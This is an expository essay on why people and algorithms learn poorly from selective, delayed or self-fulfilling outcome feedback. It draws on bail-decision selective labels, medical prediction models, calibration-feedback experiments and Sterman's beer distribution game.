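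The physicians could not have made Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski's comparison from their own experience, because it requires a diagnosis for patients whose doctors did not order an x-ray. Researchers can get one by x-raying everyone in a study or by following the other patients until it is clear whether they were ill. This works for pneumonia because an x-ray doesn't affect whether the patient has it. A rejected applicant never enters the programme, so nobody can find out how they would have done in it.

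Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski conclude that incomplete feedback may keep inefficient x-ray ordering going. Their data can't show that feedback taught the physicians which signs to use. The physicians may have learned those signs in medical school and ordered x-rays accordingly. The signs would then be associated with pneumonia among the x-rayed patients because of how the physicians ordered, even if they learned nothing from the results. The results still could not correct the physicians.

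Selective x-rays could also help explain why doctors overestimate the probability of pneumonia, which a lack of feedback alone does not explain. In the invented clinic, 10% of the x-rayed patients have pneumonia, compared with 4% of all patients with a cough. A physician who assumes the x-rayed patients are typical will overestimate the probability for everyone else. However, the physicians in the pneumonia probability study appeared to use the base rate correctly, so selective x-rays may not explain their overestimates.

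### Selective labels

Statisticians and computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to use algorithms to replace or advise human judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail decisions as its example. A court sees whether a defendant fails to return for his hearing only if a judge releases him. The recorded outcomes that an algorithm learns from are called labels, and they are selective here because human decisions determine which ones exist.

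*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem with two probabilities. Let X be the recorded facts about a person, Y = 1 if the event happens, and D = 1 if the human accepted the case. The algorithm is supposed to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the event for anyone with those facts. But the available data let it learn only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for people with those facts whom a human accepted.

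When an expert acts on something that nobody recorded, the cases with known outcomes can have a different failure rate from all the cases that look the same on file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge also sees how they behave in court and releases the 60 who seem more reliable. Nine of them, or 15%, fail to appear or commit a crime. If 16 of the 40 he jailed would have done the same, the true rate for the whole group is 25%. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will put everyone's risk at 15%. If the court then releases all 100 on its advice, 25 will fail to appear or commit a crime, not the expected 15.

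Without further assumptions, the data for this group show only that between 9 and 49 of the 100 would have failed, depending on whether none or all of the jailed defendants would have failed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what such data can establish. When the judge sees information that the algorithm lacks, the paper derives only partial answers like this one, and only for particular ways of counting errors. To get exact answers, it assumes that the human's choice was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts, and that people of every type had some chance of acceptance. The first assumption is false if the judge in the example has any skill at using the extra information.

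A court can't easily tell from its own records whether an algorithm would do better than its judges. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where researchers have met this problem, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, lending, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and social media moderation. People who use AI answers have the same problem if they see only how the answers they acted on turned out.

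The main difficulty in bail decisions is that judges can't see what detained defendants would have done if released. The waiter has a different problem, because his own actions affect the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates these two problems, calls the second "intervention effects", and notes that they can occur together. For example, a child welfare office sees some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for families it investigates, and the investigation may also affect what happens to them.

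### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Hospitals use statistical models to predict patients' outcomes, and doctors change patients' treatment because of the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that these changes can harm patients while the model's accuracy seems to improve.

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

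Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that when all of them got radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survived six months (the numbers are again invented). After the change, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast ones do. Researchers often measure a model's discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model distinguishes survivors from the rest better than before, but only because its use led to 20 more deaths among patients with fast tumours.

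A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. If a model finds patients at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them medication that prevents many of the attacks, the patients' heart attack rate moves closer to everyone else's. The AUC then falls, and the hospital may abandon a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore reject the rule that a high AUC is good and a low one bad. In their simulations, the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

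Checking calibration would catch the radiotherapy problem, at least at first, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and now only 20% survive. But the heart attack model would also become miscalibrated, because fewer of its high-risk patients have heart attacks than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference, so it is useless for deciding treatment. Miscalibration is therefore to be expected when people act on a prediction, whether that helps or harms patients.

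The radiotherapy model could also regain its calibration in a misleading way. If the centre updates it with the latest records, the model will predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% will survive, but the new records will contain no evidence that 40% could have survived.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that had previously treated everybody or nobody. Real hospitals have usually treated some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work. They also say that the American and European medicines regulators' plans for monitoring such models focus on predictive performance, which can mislead.

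Doctors can cause the outcomes they predict even without a model. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a hypothetical 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect that he will never recover a life worth having, and with his family's agreement they withdraw life support. This leads to his death whether or not the prognosis was right, so if it was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that such a prediction may be correct, since many of these patients would have died anyway. Even then, the prediction caused the death to happen as it did, and the doctors' record looks the same for patients who would have lived.

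This could make some professionals look better calibrated than they are. The intensive care physicians who were reasonably well calibrated about survival may sometimes have limited treatment for patients they expected to die. If they did, some of their accuracy came from their own decisions. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*, a neurological study, tried to allow for withdrawal of treatment in its data but notes that the bias is hard to remove completely. This bias typically makes prognostic tests look better than they are.

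A fixed rule can also hide improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some stem-cell transplant patients. If the technology improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't find out, because it never uses the technology on them.

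### Accepting some cases at random

The most direct remedy is to accept some cases that the expert would have turned down. The admissions officer could give 150 places to the applicants she rates highest and draw lots among the other 850 for the last 50. If her scores correlate 0.4 with potential and the programme has no effect, about 75% of her choices will succeed, compared with about 46% of the lottery winners. If she has no skill and the programme raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, 80% of both groups will succeed. With only 50 lottery winners, the 46% figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but that is precise enough to tell these two situations apart.

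Following the applicants who lost the lottery would also let her measure the programme's effect. Winners and losers come from the same pool, so any difference in their outcomes beyond chance comes from admission. The staff shouldn't know who got in by lottery, or they may give the officer's favourites better mentors and create the gap she is trying to measure.

The loss from the experiment depends on whether the officer is skilled, as it did for the waiter. If she is, the lottery replaces 50 people, about 33 of whom would have succeeded, with 50 others, about 23 of whom will, so there are about ten fewer successes a year. If she has no skill, the lottery doesn't reduce the number of successes. A confident officer will therefore expect to lose many successes by running the experiment, although she may be the one who most needs it.

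Sometimes randomising would do too much harm. A court can't release defendants by lottery if some of them are likely to be violent, and doctors can't withhold life support at random. Randomising only borderline cases reduces the harm, but decision-makers then learn only about those cases. In medicine, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives a prediction model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This doesn't require interpreting the AUC. The trial tests whether using the model helps patients, not whether its predictions are right, and it needs enough caregivers for a fair comparison.

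### Comparing strict and lenient judges

If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, this is close to an experiment. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the outcomes of those released by lenient judges show what happens to people strict judges would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to compare algorithms with judges.

Suppose two judges each get 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 140 (20%) fail to appear or commit a crime. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 210 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released and 200 others, those 200 account for the extra 70 failures, a rate of 35%. So the strict judge was right that the 200 were riskier, though 65% of them would have appeared and committed no crime.

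The same data can test an algorithm. The algorithm removes the 200 defendants it rates riskiest from the 900 the lenient judge released, leaving 700. If 110 of those 700 failed, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge, who also released 700 people but had 140 failures.

This method exposes nobody to new risk, but it needs a lot of data. In the example, the true rate for the extra 200 defendants could be anywhere from about 18% to 52% because of chance alone. The method also fails if the judges disagree about who is risky as well as about how much risk to accept, since the lenient judge may then jail people the strict one would release. It gives no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

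When a case's outcome is unknown, one option is to trust the decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that assigns a bad outcome to cases that several decision-makers consistently reject. This is reasonable if their agreement reflects knowledge, but people can also share a mistake, as the Warsaw bridge players did. An algorithm trained on the players' agreement would have learned the same mistake.

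### Following up the rejected

Employers, colleges and clinics can also trace the people they turned away. For a diagnosis like pneumonia, this can show whether the doctor was right, because the patient's condition doesn't depend on whether the doctor ordered an x-ray. Tracing people takes money and patience, and x-raying everyone would expose many healthy people to a small dose of radiation.

Following up both admitted and rejected applicants doesn't separate an admissions officer's skill from the programme's effect. The skilled officer would find that 73% of the people she admitted succeeded and 44% of those she rejected did. The unskilled officer with the helpful programme would find 80% and 50%. The gap is about 30 points in both cases, so both would probably conclude that they had chosen well. Follow-up would show a lack of skill only when rejected applicants did as well as admitted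 ones, as they did for the officer with the strong pool. To tell skill from the programme's effect, an officer also needs to know how often applicants succeeded before the programme existed, or to admit applicants by lottery.

*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on coma patients at one hospital whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis. They were discharged in a coma or unresponsive, and none made an unexpected late recovery. The hospital's doctors took this as a sign that their prognoses were probably not self-fulfilling. This is reassuring, but doctors and families did not choose at random whose treatment to continue, so these patients may differ from those who died after treatment was withdrawn. The small number of patients also leaves the recovery rate uncertain. If none of 50 such patients recovered,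 for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that hospitals using AI to judge whether treatment is futile could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. It acknowledges that this leaves the system less data to learn from, and suggests relying more on patients who were treated despite a poor predicted outcome. But the more often doctors follow the predictions, the fewer such patients there will be, and a hospital that always followed them would have none.

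## Laboratory experiments that give or withhold feedback

An experimenter already knows the answer to every question she asks, and participants' guesses can't change it, whereas a hospital can't find out how its patients would have done under a treatment they never got. The experimenter can therefore show the answers to one group, hide them from another, and compare how well the two groups judge afterwards.

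Psychologists have run many experiments on outcome feedback, and the results seem to conflict. In one, people who had seen 120 outcomes were about as overconfident as people who had seen none. In another, seeing two outcomes helped as much as seeing ten. Part of the explanation is that people can learn two things from feedback. A judge can learn that her probabilities are generally too high and lower them all, which improves the reliability part of her Brier score. She can also learn which cues go with which outcomes and use them to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, which improves the resolution part.

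### Calibration feedback

A tally of hits and misses helps people correct a bias. In the most intensive test that Stone and Opel describe, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, choosing between two answers and saying how sure they were. After each session, people got their calibration curve and scores and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first session, but their discrimination did not. The gain carried over only modestly to some other kinds of probability judgment, and not at all to others.

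These quiz questions had little in common except the scale on which people stated their confidence. The participants still learned to use the scale better once someone tallied their results for them, although Keren argued that feedback teaches only when the cases are related. Without a tally, people seem to learn much less from unrelated questions. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) cites two experiments, one of them Keren's, in which people saw the answer to each question and their overconfidence did not change. In a third, feedback helped people who took the quiz on a computer but not those who took it on paper, though each group had only ten people.

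In Benson and Önkal's study, forecasters predicted college football games, and those who received feedback on their calibration improved it in a single step. Others received feedback on their discrimination, meaning how well they separated winners from losers, which gave them no new information about football. According to Stone and Opel, this group improved on no measure.

Stone and Opel compared the two kinds of learning in one experiment. Eighty-four psychology students who knew little about art history saw 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received calibration curves of their own answers and a few minutes of advice. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the periods, and a third did an unrelated task. Afterward, everyone judged 100 new slides.

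| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Share right, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Share right, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own calibration curve | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 56% → 58% | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 73% → 75% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 57% → 71% | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 74% → 81% |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 58% → 60% | 4.9 → 2.3 points | 75% → 79% |

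The students who saw their calibration curves became less overconfident mainly by avoiding extreme answers. Most of their later probabilities lay between 30% and 70%, while the other two groups still used 0% and 100% most often. The experimenter had advised the students who saw their curves to avoid extremes, so they may simply have followed that advice, which required no knowledge of art. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because overconfidence fell a little in the untrained group too. The difference between the students who saw their curves and the untrained group was barely statistically significant for the hard slides and not significant for the easy ones.

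The lecture taught students a rule without showing them how well they were applying it. Judging from the figures, their average confidence rose by about 15 points on both sets of slides. Their accuracy rose by nearly as much on the hard slides, but by only 7 points on the easy ones. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture described each period in such absolute terms that students expected to get nearly everything right. Even so, the lecture improved their Brier score on the hard slides at least as much as the calibration curves did (from 0.287 to 0.233, against 0.293 to 0.259).

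Stone and Opel point out that medical schools teach the signs of disease but give little guidance on turning that knowledge into probabilities. They suggest this may partly explain why clinicians are often poorly calibrated.

### Outcomes without a tally

People can learn a simple rule from very few outcomes. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) had one group of paid volunteers study examples marked with the correct answers and another group study the same examples unmarked. The volunteers didn't judge these examples first, so they got no feedback on their own judgments. Both groups then judged new cases and gave the probability that they were right.

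| Task | Answers marked: right | Answers marked: confidence | Unmarked: right | Unmarked: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European or American handwriting | 77% | 75% | 53% | 65% |
| Malignant or benign ulcer | 76% | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Share price up or down | 49% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| Winner among three racehorses | 42% | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| European or Asian child's drawing | 54% | 67% | 52% | 68% |

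People learned the first two tasks and became well calibrated or slightly underconfident, although Fischhoff and Slovic had chosen tasks they thought nobody could learn and expected the marked examples to give people false confidence. In a later experiment, people who saw just one marked example of each kind got 63% right on handwriting and 71% on ulcers. The ulcer task was artificially clear, though, because the researchers chose invented cases whose known diagnostic signs pointed overwhelmingly to one answer.

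On the other three tasks, people learned almost nothing from the answers, and both groups were badly overconfident. The groups that saw no answers were about 65% sure on nearly every task, whether or not they could do it. Fischhoff and Slovic then told people that the drawings task might be impossible and invited them to answer 50% every time if they felt totally uncertain. Only 6 of 76 did so. Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that people trust a rule simply because they could think of one. Their comparisons are somewhat weaker than a true experiment because, in most of them, volunteers were grouped by the date they found convenient, not at random.

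Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, gave people feedback on their own judgments. They asked 114 psychology students to imagine they were lawyers guessing whether potential jurors thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. The "jurors" were real people from a 1993 American survey, and the students saw each one's age, political party, drinking, attendance at religious services and view of premarital sex. Half the students learned the juror's actual opinion after each of 120 guesses. Everyone then judged 60 more jurors without feedback.

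Students who had to rely on their own judgment were 75% confident and right 62% of the time if they had seen the 120 outcomes, and 76% confident and right 61% of the time if they had seen none. Someone who looked only at a juror's view of premarital sex would have been right about 70% of the time, so even the students who had seen the outcomes had not learned to rely on the best single cue.

Other students could click a button to see the prediction of a formula that was right 74% of the time on new cases. They clicked for fewer than half of the jurors. At the end, Sieck and Arkes asked them how often they had been right when they disagreed with the formula. Students who had seen outcomes said 49%, and the others said 61%. In both groups the true figure was about 25%. Seeing outcomes had lowered students' estimates of their overall record but not their confidence about the next juror. Sieck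 and Arkes suggest that a single case, such as a very religious person who doesn't drink, brings to mind a compelling theory about what that person must think.

In a second experiment, 148 paid participants all saw outcomes. Some also saw bar charts comparing their average confidence with their percentage correct, with a separate chart for cases where they had disagreed with the formula. This ordinary calibration feedback did not reduce their overconfidence.

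Sieck and Arkes then made the feedback harder to ignore. After seeing the chart, participants had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct, and how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. The computer didn't let them continue until every entry was correct. In a preliminary check without the formula, people who did this were 71% confident on later jurors, compared with 75% for a control group. Both groups were right 56% to 58% of the time, so people who had worked out the size of their error corrected only a small part of it.

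In the main experiment, 75 students could consult the formula, and the enhanced feedback reduced overconfidence from 10 percentage points to 6. Students who got the feedback consulted the formula for 68% of jurors, against 48% in the control group, and were right 68% of the time instead of 64%. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, so the students with feedback were better calibrated because they used the formula more.

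### Inflation forecasts

Outcome feedback worked better in Niu and Harvey's experiments. They recruited 102 people online and showed them ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. Participants forecast the next year's figure and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of it. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten countries, while the other saw no outcomes. Neither group got feedback on the last ten.

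Participants who got feedback were overconfident by 24 points on both the first ten countries and the last ten. Those without feedback went from 29 points to 38. Feedback didn't make people less overconfident, but it seems to have kept them from becoming more confident with practice. The benefit continued after the feedback stopped. Niu and Harvey take this as evidence that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder because they knew they would see the answer.

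Feedback did not help people tell which countries' inflation was easy to forecast and which was hard. Niu and Harvey's regressions imply that average confidence was about the same for every country. Feedback lowered average confidence from about 57% to 48%, but the forecasts were right only about a quarter of the time. A person who answered 50% every time would have had a better Brier score (0.25) than the feedback group (0.29).

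Feedback made the forecasts themselves less biased but more erratic. People who saw no outcomes overestimated inflation by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and those who saw outcomes overestimated it by 0.22. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 0.88 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the outcomes made inflation look more volatile, and that people imitated this volatility in their forecasts. They point out that an organisation can average out this kind of noise by combining several people's forecasts, but that a bias they all share would remain.

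In a second experiment, with 388 participants in the analysis, people got feedback two, five or ten times, or not at all. More feedback brought no further improvement. Across all the feedback groups, overconfidence was about 4 points lower than among people who got none. Instead of single results, half of the feedback groups saw averages, such as a message that they had overestimated by 0.52 points on average over the last two countries. These averages reduced the bias in forecasts no more than single results did, and people who got them were 5 points more overconfident.

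### Why outcomes rarely teach a rule

Niu and Harvey illustrate a task with several cues by the example of predicting students' exam grades from their past marks, coursework and absences. A simple version of the rule is:

grade = a × past marks + b × coursework + c × absences + luck

A teacher who forecasts 70 and then sees a grade of 60 knows she was 10 points too high. She can't tell whether she gave too much weight to past marks or too little to absences, or whether the student had a bad day. Even if luck played no part, she would need at least three students to work out the three weights. With luck involved, she would need many more, and she would have to remember each student's cues and grade.

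Niu and Harvey's review of this research finds that people generally fail to learn from outcomes when there are more than two or three cues, or when the relationship between the cues and the outcome is not linear. In some complex tasks, outcome feedback makes people perform worse. Hammond, Summers and Deane found in 1973 that people who saw the correct answers did worse than people who didn't. A possible reason, cited by Sieck and Arkes, is that people tend to switch to another rule after an error, even when the one they were using was the best available.

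Researchers have disagreed about why people learn so little from outcomes. In 1980 Berndt Brehmer argued that people lack the mental equipment for tasks that involve chance. Todd and Hammond had earlier suggested that outcomes don't show people what to change. Later experiments favour Todd and Hammond's explanation. When the cues are several advisers' estimates of the answer, people can see directly from the outcome which adviser was furthest off, and they learn how much to trust each adviser much faster than they learn the weights of ordinary cues. Both kinds of task involve chance, so chance can't be the only obstacle.

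Unlike outcome feedback, cognitive feedback tells people how the cues relate to the result. In their 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor found that this information about the task was more effective than outcome feedback. The later baseball experiment, in which Balzer and colleagues tested the parts of cognitive feedback separately, supported this finding. But someone has to know the rule to teach it, and for many professional judgments nobody does. People may also overestimate how much they have learned from a rule, as the art history lecture showed.

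Feedback can also do harm in ordinary work. In 1996 Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 measured effects of feedback on performance. Feedback helped on average, but it lowered performance in more than a third of cases. Most of the studies did not ask people to state probabilities, so they don't show how often feedback harms calibration.

### Why some experiments found a benefit

A student in the juror experiment who found a rule as good as the formula, which is right about three times in four, would still be wrong about 30 times in 120. Each error would look like a reason to drop the rule. A single outcome is therefore very weak evidence of whether a rule is good.

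The same 120 outcomes contain strong evidence of a constant bias. A student who is 75% confident on average should be right about 90 times. If she is right only 74 times, bad luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. She could correct her confidence without knowing which cues misled her, as Niu and Harvey's participants partly did.

The juror experiment is a problem for this explanation, because its participants saw many outcomes and didn't correct the bias either. To correct it, they would have had to keep count, and nobody asked them to. A juror's answer also showed them only whether a guess was right, while the inflation figures showed Niu and Harvey's participants the direction and size of their errors. Someone who forecasts 1.11% and sees 0.48% learns at once how hard it is to get within 20% of the right answer, which would explain why two outcomes helped as much as ten.

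Surprise may matter as well. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. When Stankov and Crawford gave people outcome feedback on a vocabulary test, overconfidence increased, presumably because people felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that the effect of feedback on overconfidence depends on how accurately it shows people their own performance.

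The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the juror experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with a reduction in overconfidence of up to about 5 points, and Niu and Harvey found a reduction of about 4 points with more than three times as many participants.

Niu and Harvey report that in Benson and Önkal's study, the participants who got only outcome feedback became less biased over the four weekly sessions, but their overall scores got worse and their discrimination did not change. Every group got some feedback, so practice alone might have produced these changes.

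### What short experiments can't test

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people recruited online, and they knew little about the subject. Stone and Opel excluded anyone who had taken an art history course. A radiologist has already learned many of the rules of her field, so she may gain less from instruction about cues and more from a record of her own confidence. But knowledge may also make people less willing to accept correction. Sieck and Arkes describe an earlier experiment in which people picked baseball's most valuable player for each of 19 seasons. The researchers told them that choosing the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used this rule less, did worse and were more confident.

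Most of the tasks were also simpler than professional work. Sieck and Arkes's students saw the same five facts about every juror and didn't have to decide which facts to look for, as a nurse does with a sick infant. Feedback usually came within seconds or at the end of a session, so these experiments don't show what happens when outcomes arrive months later.

The sessions were also short. Niu and Harvey gave the feedback and the test of lasting learning in the same sitting, and they say the learning might not last for hours or days. Participants in the juror experiment saw 120 outcomes, while a bridge expert sees thousands of deals over many years. Kahneman and Klein's account requires prolonged practice, so failure to learn a rule in an afternoon is weak evidence against it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made about 2,200 judgments, the most in any of these studies, but the quiz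 questions shared no rule they could have learned.

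## Simulated systems in which consequences come late

In the quiz and forecasting experiments, a wrong answer to one question did not make the next one harder. At work, earlier decisions often affect later ones. A manager who orders too much this month, for example, starts the next one with a full warehouse. Psychologists call this a dynamic decision task, where each choice changes the situation for the next, often after a delay. Simulations let them study years of such decisions in an hour, in a system whose workings they know exactly.

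John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, illustrates the difficulty with two everyday examples. Someone driving in a nail can look after each blow and keep hitting until the nail is flush with the board. A diner using the same method would order another meal whenever a waiter passed until he was no longer hungry, and would end up with a table full of dinners because the food arrives long after the order.

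### The beer distribution game

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that he published as an article two years later, Sterman (1987) studied people playing a board game that MIT had used for decades to teach management students. Four players run a brewery's supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week a player receives an order from the stage below, ships as much as she can, and orders more from the stage above. Orders and deliveries both take time, so beer arrives three or four weeks after she orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. She pays 50 cents a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case she owes. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

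The game starts with 12 cases at each stage and customers buying four cases a week. The only change is that customers start buying eight cases a week in week 5 and continue until the game ends in about week 36.

Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included MIT students and business executives. These are the averages:

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
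| Highest weekly order (cases) | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

The retailer's stock ran down first, then the wholesaler's, and so on up the supply chain. Players ordered more as their stock fell. Weeks later, a large amount of beer arrived and they stopped ordering, which left their suppliers with unwanted beer. Customers had raised their orders by four cases a week, while the factory raised its orders by 28 cases a week.

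The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. Sterman found the benchmark by searching by computer for the lowest-cost version of a simple ordering rule that used only information the players had. The benchmark assumes that all four stages follow this rule, so one careful player could not have reached it if the other three panicked. It is therefore a better measure of the teams' performance than of any one player's. The 11 games came from a set of 48. Sterman dropped the rest because of bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more common in the most erratic games, so the results probably make the players look slightly better than they were.

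### Beer that is already on its way

Sterman then looked for a rule that would reproduce the players' orders. With simpler symbols than his, it is:

order = expected demand + a × (T − stock − s × beer on order)

- a is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up in one week.
- s is the share of the beer on order that she takes into account. At 1 she counts all of it, and at 0 she forgets each order until it arrives.
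- T is her target for stock plus the beer on order that she counts.

In Sterman's ordering rule for the beer distribution game, a is the share of the gap between desired and actual stock that a player tries to close each week, and s is the share of the beer already on order that she counts as stock. Any backlog counts as negative stock, and she orders nothing if the rule gives a number below zero. Costs are lowest when a and s are both 1. Sterman estimated each player's values from her orders, and they averaged 0.26 for a and 0.34 for s. Only five players counted more than two thirds of the beer on order. The rule explained about 71% of the variation in the average player's orders.

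In an example with invented numbers, two beer wholesalers order from a supplier that never runs out and delivers every order three weeks later. Weekly demand at each rises from four cases to eight in week 1. Both wholesalers want 12 cases in stock, know that demand will stay at eight, and try to make up the whole shortfall each week. The first ignores the beer already on order, while the second counts it and so aims for a total of 28 cases, made up of 12 in stock and two weekly orders of eight that have yet to arrive.

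In week 1 both have 8 cases left. The first orders 8 + (12 − 8) = 12. The second already has 8 cases on order, so she orders 8 + (28 − 8 − 8) = 20.

| Week | First wholesaler: stock | First wholesaler: order | Second wholesaler: stock | Second wholesaler: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
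| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 13 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

One wholesaler places a single large order, runs out of stock for a week, then returns to her target and stays there. Another sees the same shortage three weeks in a row and orders to cover it each time. Her stock swings more and more widely, and by week 17 she has 40 cases, although her customers' orders have not changed since week 1.

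Two of Sterman's factory players behaved much like these wholesalers. The first tried to correct 65% of the gap each week and ignored the beer on order. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. The second counted all the beer on order and corrected 35% of the gap. In that game the distributor's orders reached 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

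Carelessness explains little of the cost. When Sterman replaced the players with rules fitted to their own decisions, which removed the random week-to-week variation in their orders, costs fell by about 5%. Replacing them with the best version of the rule would have cut costs by 90%. The small gain from consistency fits Goldberg's finding that a formula imitating a clinician usually beats the clinician, but most of the loss in the beer game came from the rule itself.

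### Why the players blamed the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases a week to a peak of 12 to 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Distributors and factories drew the biggest waves. Many players were shocked to learn the real pattern, and some refused to believe it. They had felt at the mercy of customers who demanded more beer and then stopped buying just as it arrived. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings.

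Sterman calls these "open-loop" explanations, meaning that people attribute events to outside forces and overlook how their own decisions affect their situation. Such explanations shape what people try to learn. Many players said they would have done better with better demand forecasts, but a perfect forecast would not have helped the first wholesaler, who knew exactly what her customers would buy.

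Some players had reason to blame customers. A factory player saw only the distributor's orders, which soared and collapsed, and nobody told her that customers' orders were steadier. But the retailers saw customers' orders every week, and their costs were still eight times the benchmark. Wrong beliefs about customers can't have caused their mistakes, though impatience with a wholesaler who had run out of stock might have.

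The players resemble Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter, whose good service helps to produce the tips he predicts. But the waiter's error produces results that look like success, whereas the players could see that they were doing badly and were misled by that feedback about the cause.

### Late outcomes, tangled outcomes and wrong models

A beer game player faces three obstacles at once. Her results come late, and she can't credit them to a single choice. For example, the 32 cases that the first wholesaler finds in her warehouse in week 7 come from four separate orders. Finally, a player with the wrong model of the system will misread even a prompt and clear result. Other experiments come close to isolating each obstacle.

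The purest tests of delayed feedback come from category learning. W. Todd Maddox and colleagues (2003) had people sort patches of stripes into groups and told them whether they were right either immediately or up to ten seconds later. Some people had to learn a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "wide stripes go in group A". Others had to combine the stripes' width and tilt in a way that is hard to describe. The delay harmed learning in the second task but not in the first. Maddox and colleagues proposed that people can keep a rule in mind while they wait if they can put it into words, while the other kind of learning depends on a brain signal that must follow the response within a few seconds. J. David Smith and colleagues (2014) later gave people their results only after every sixth answer, and the gap between the two kinds of learning was again large. John Dunn, Ben Newell and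 Michael Kalish (2012) disputed the explanation. They found that the effect depended on details of the procedure, including what people saw on the screen during the wait, and argued that the results don't require two separate learning systems.

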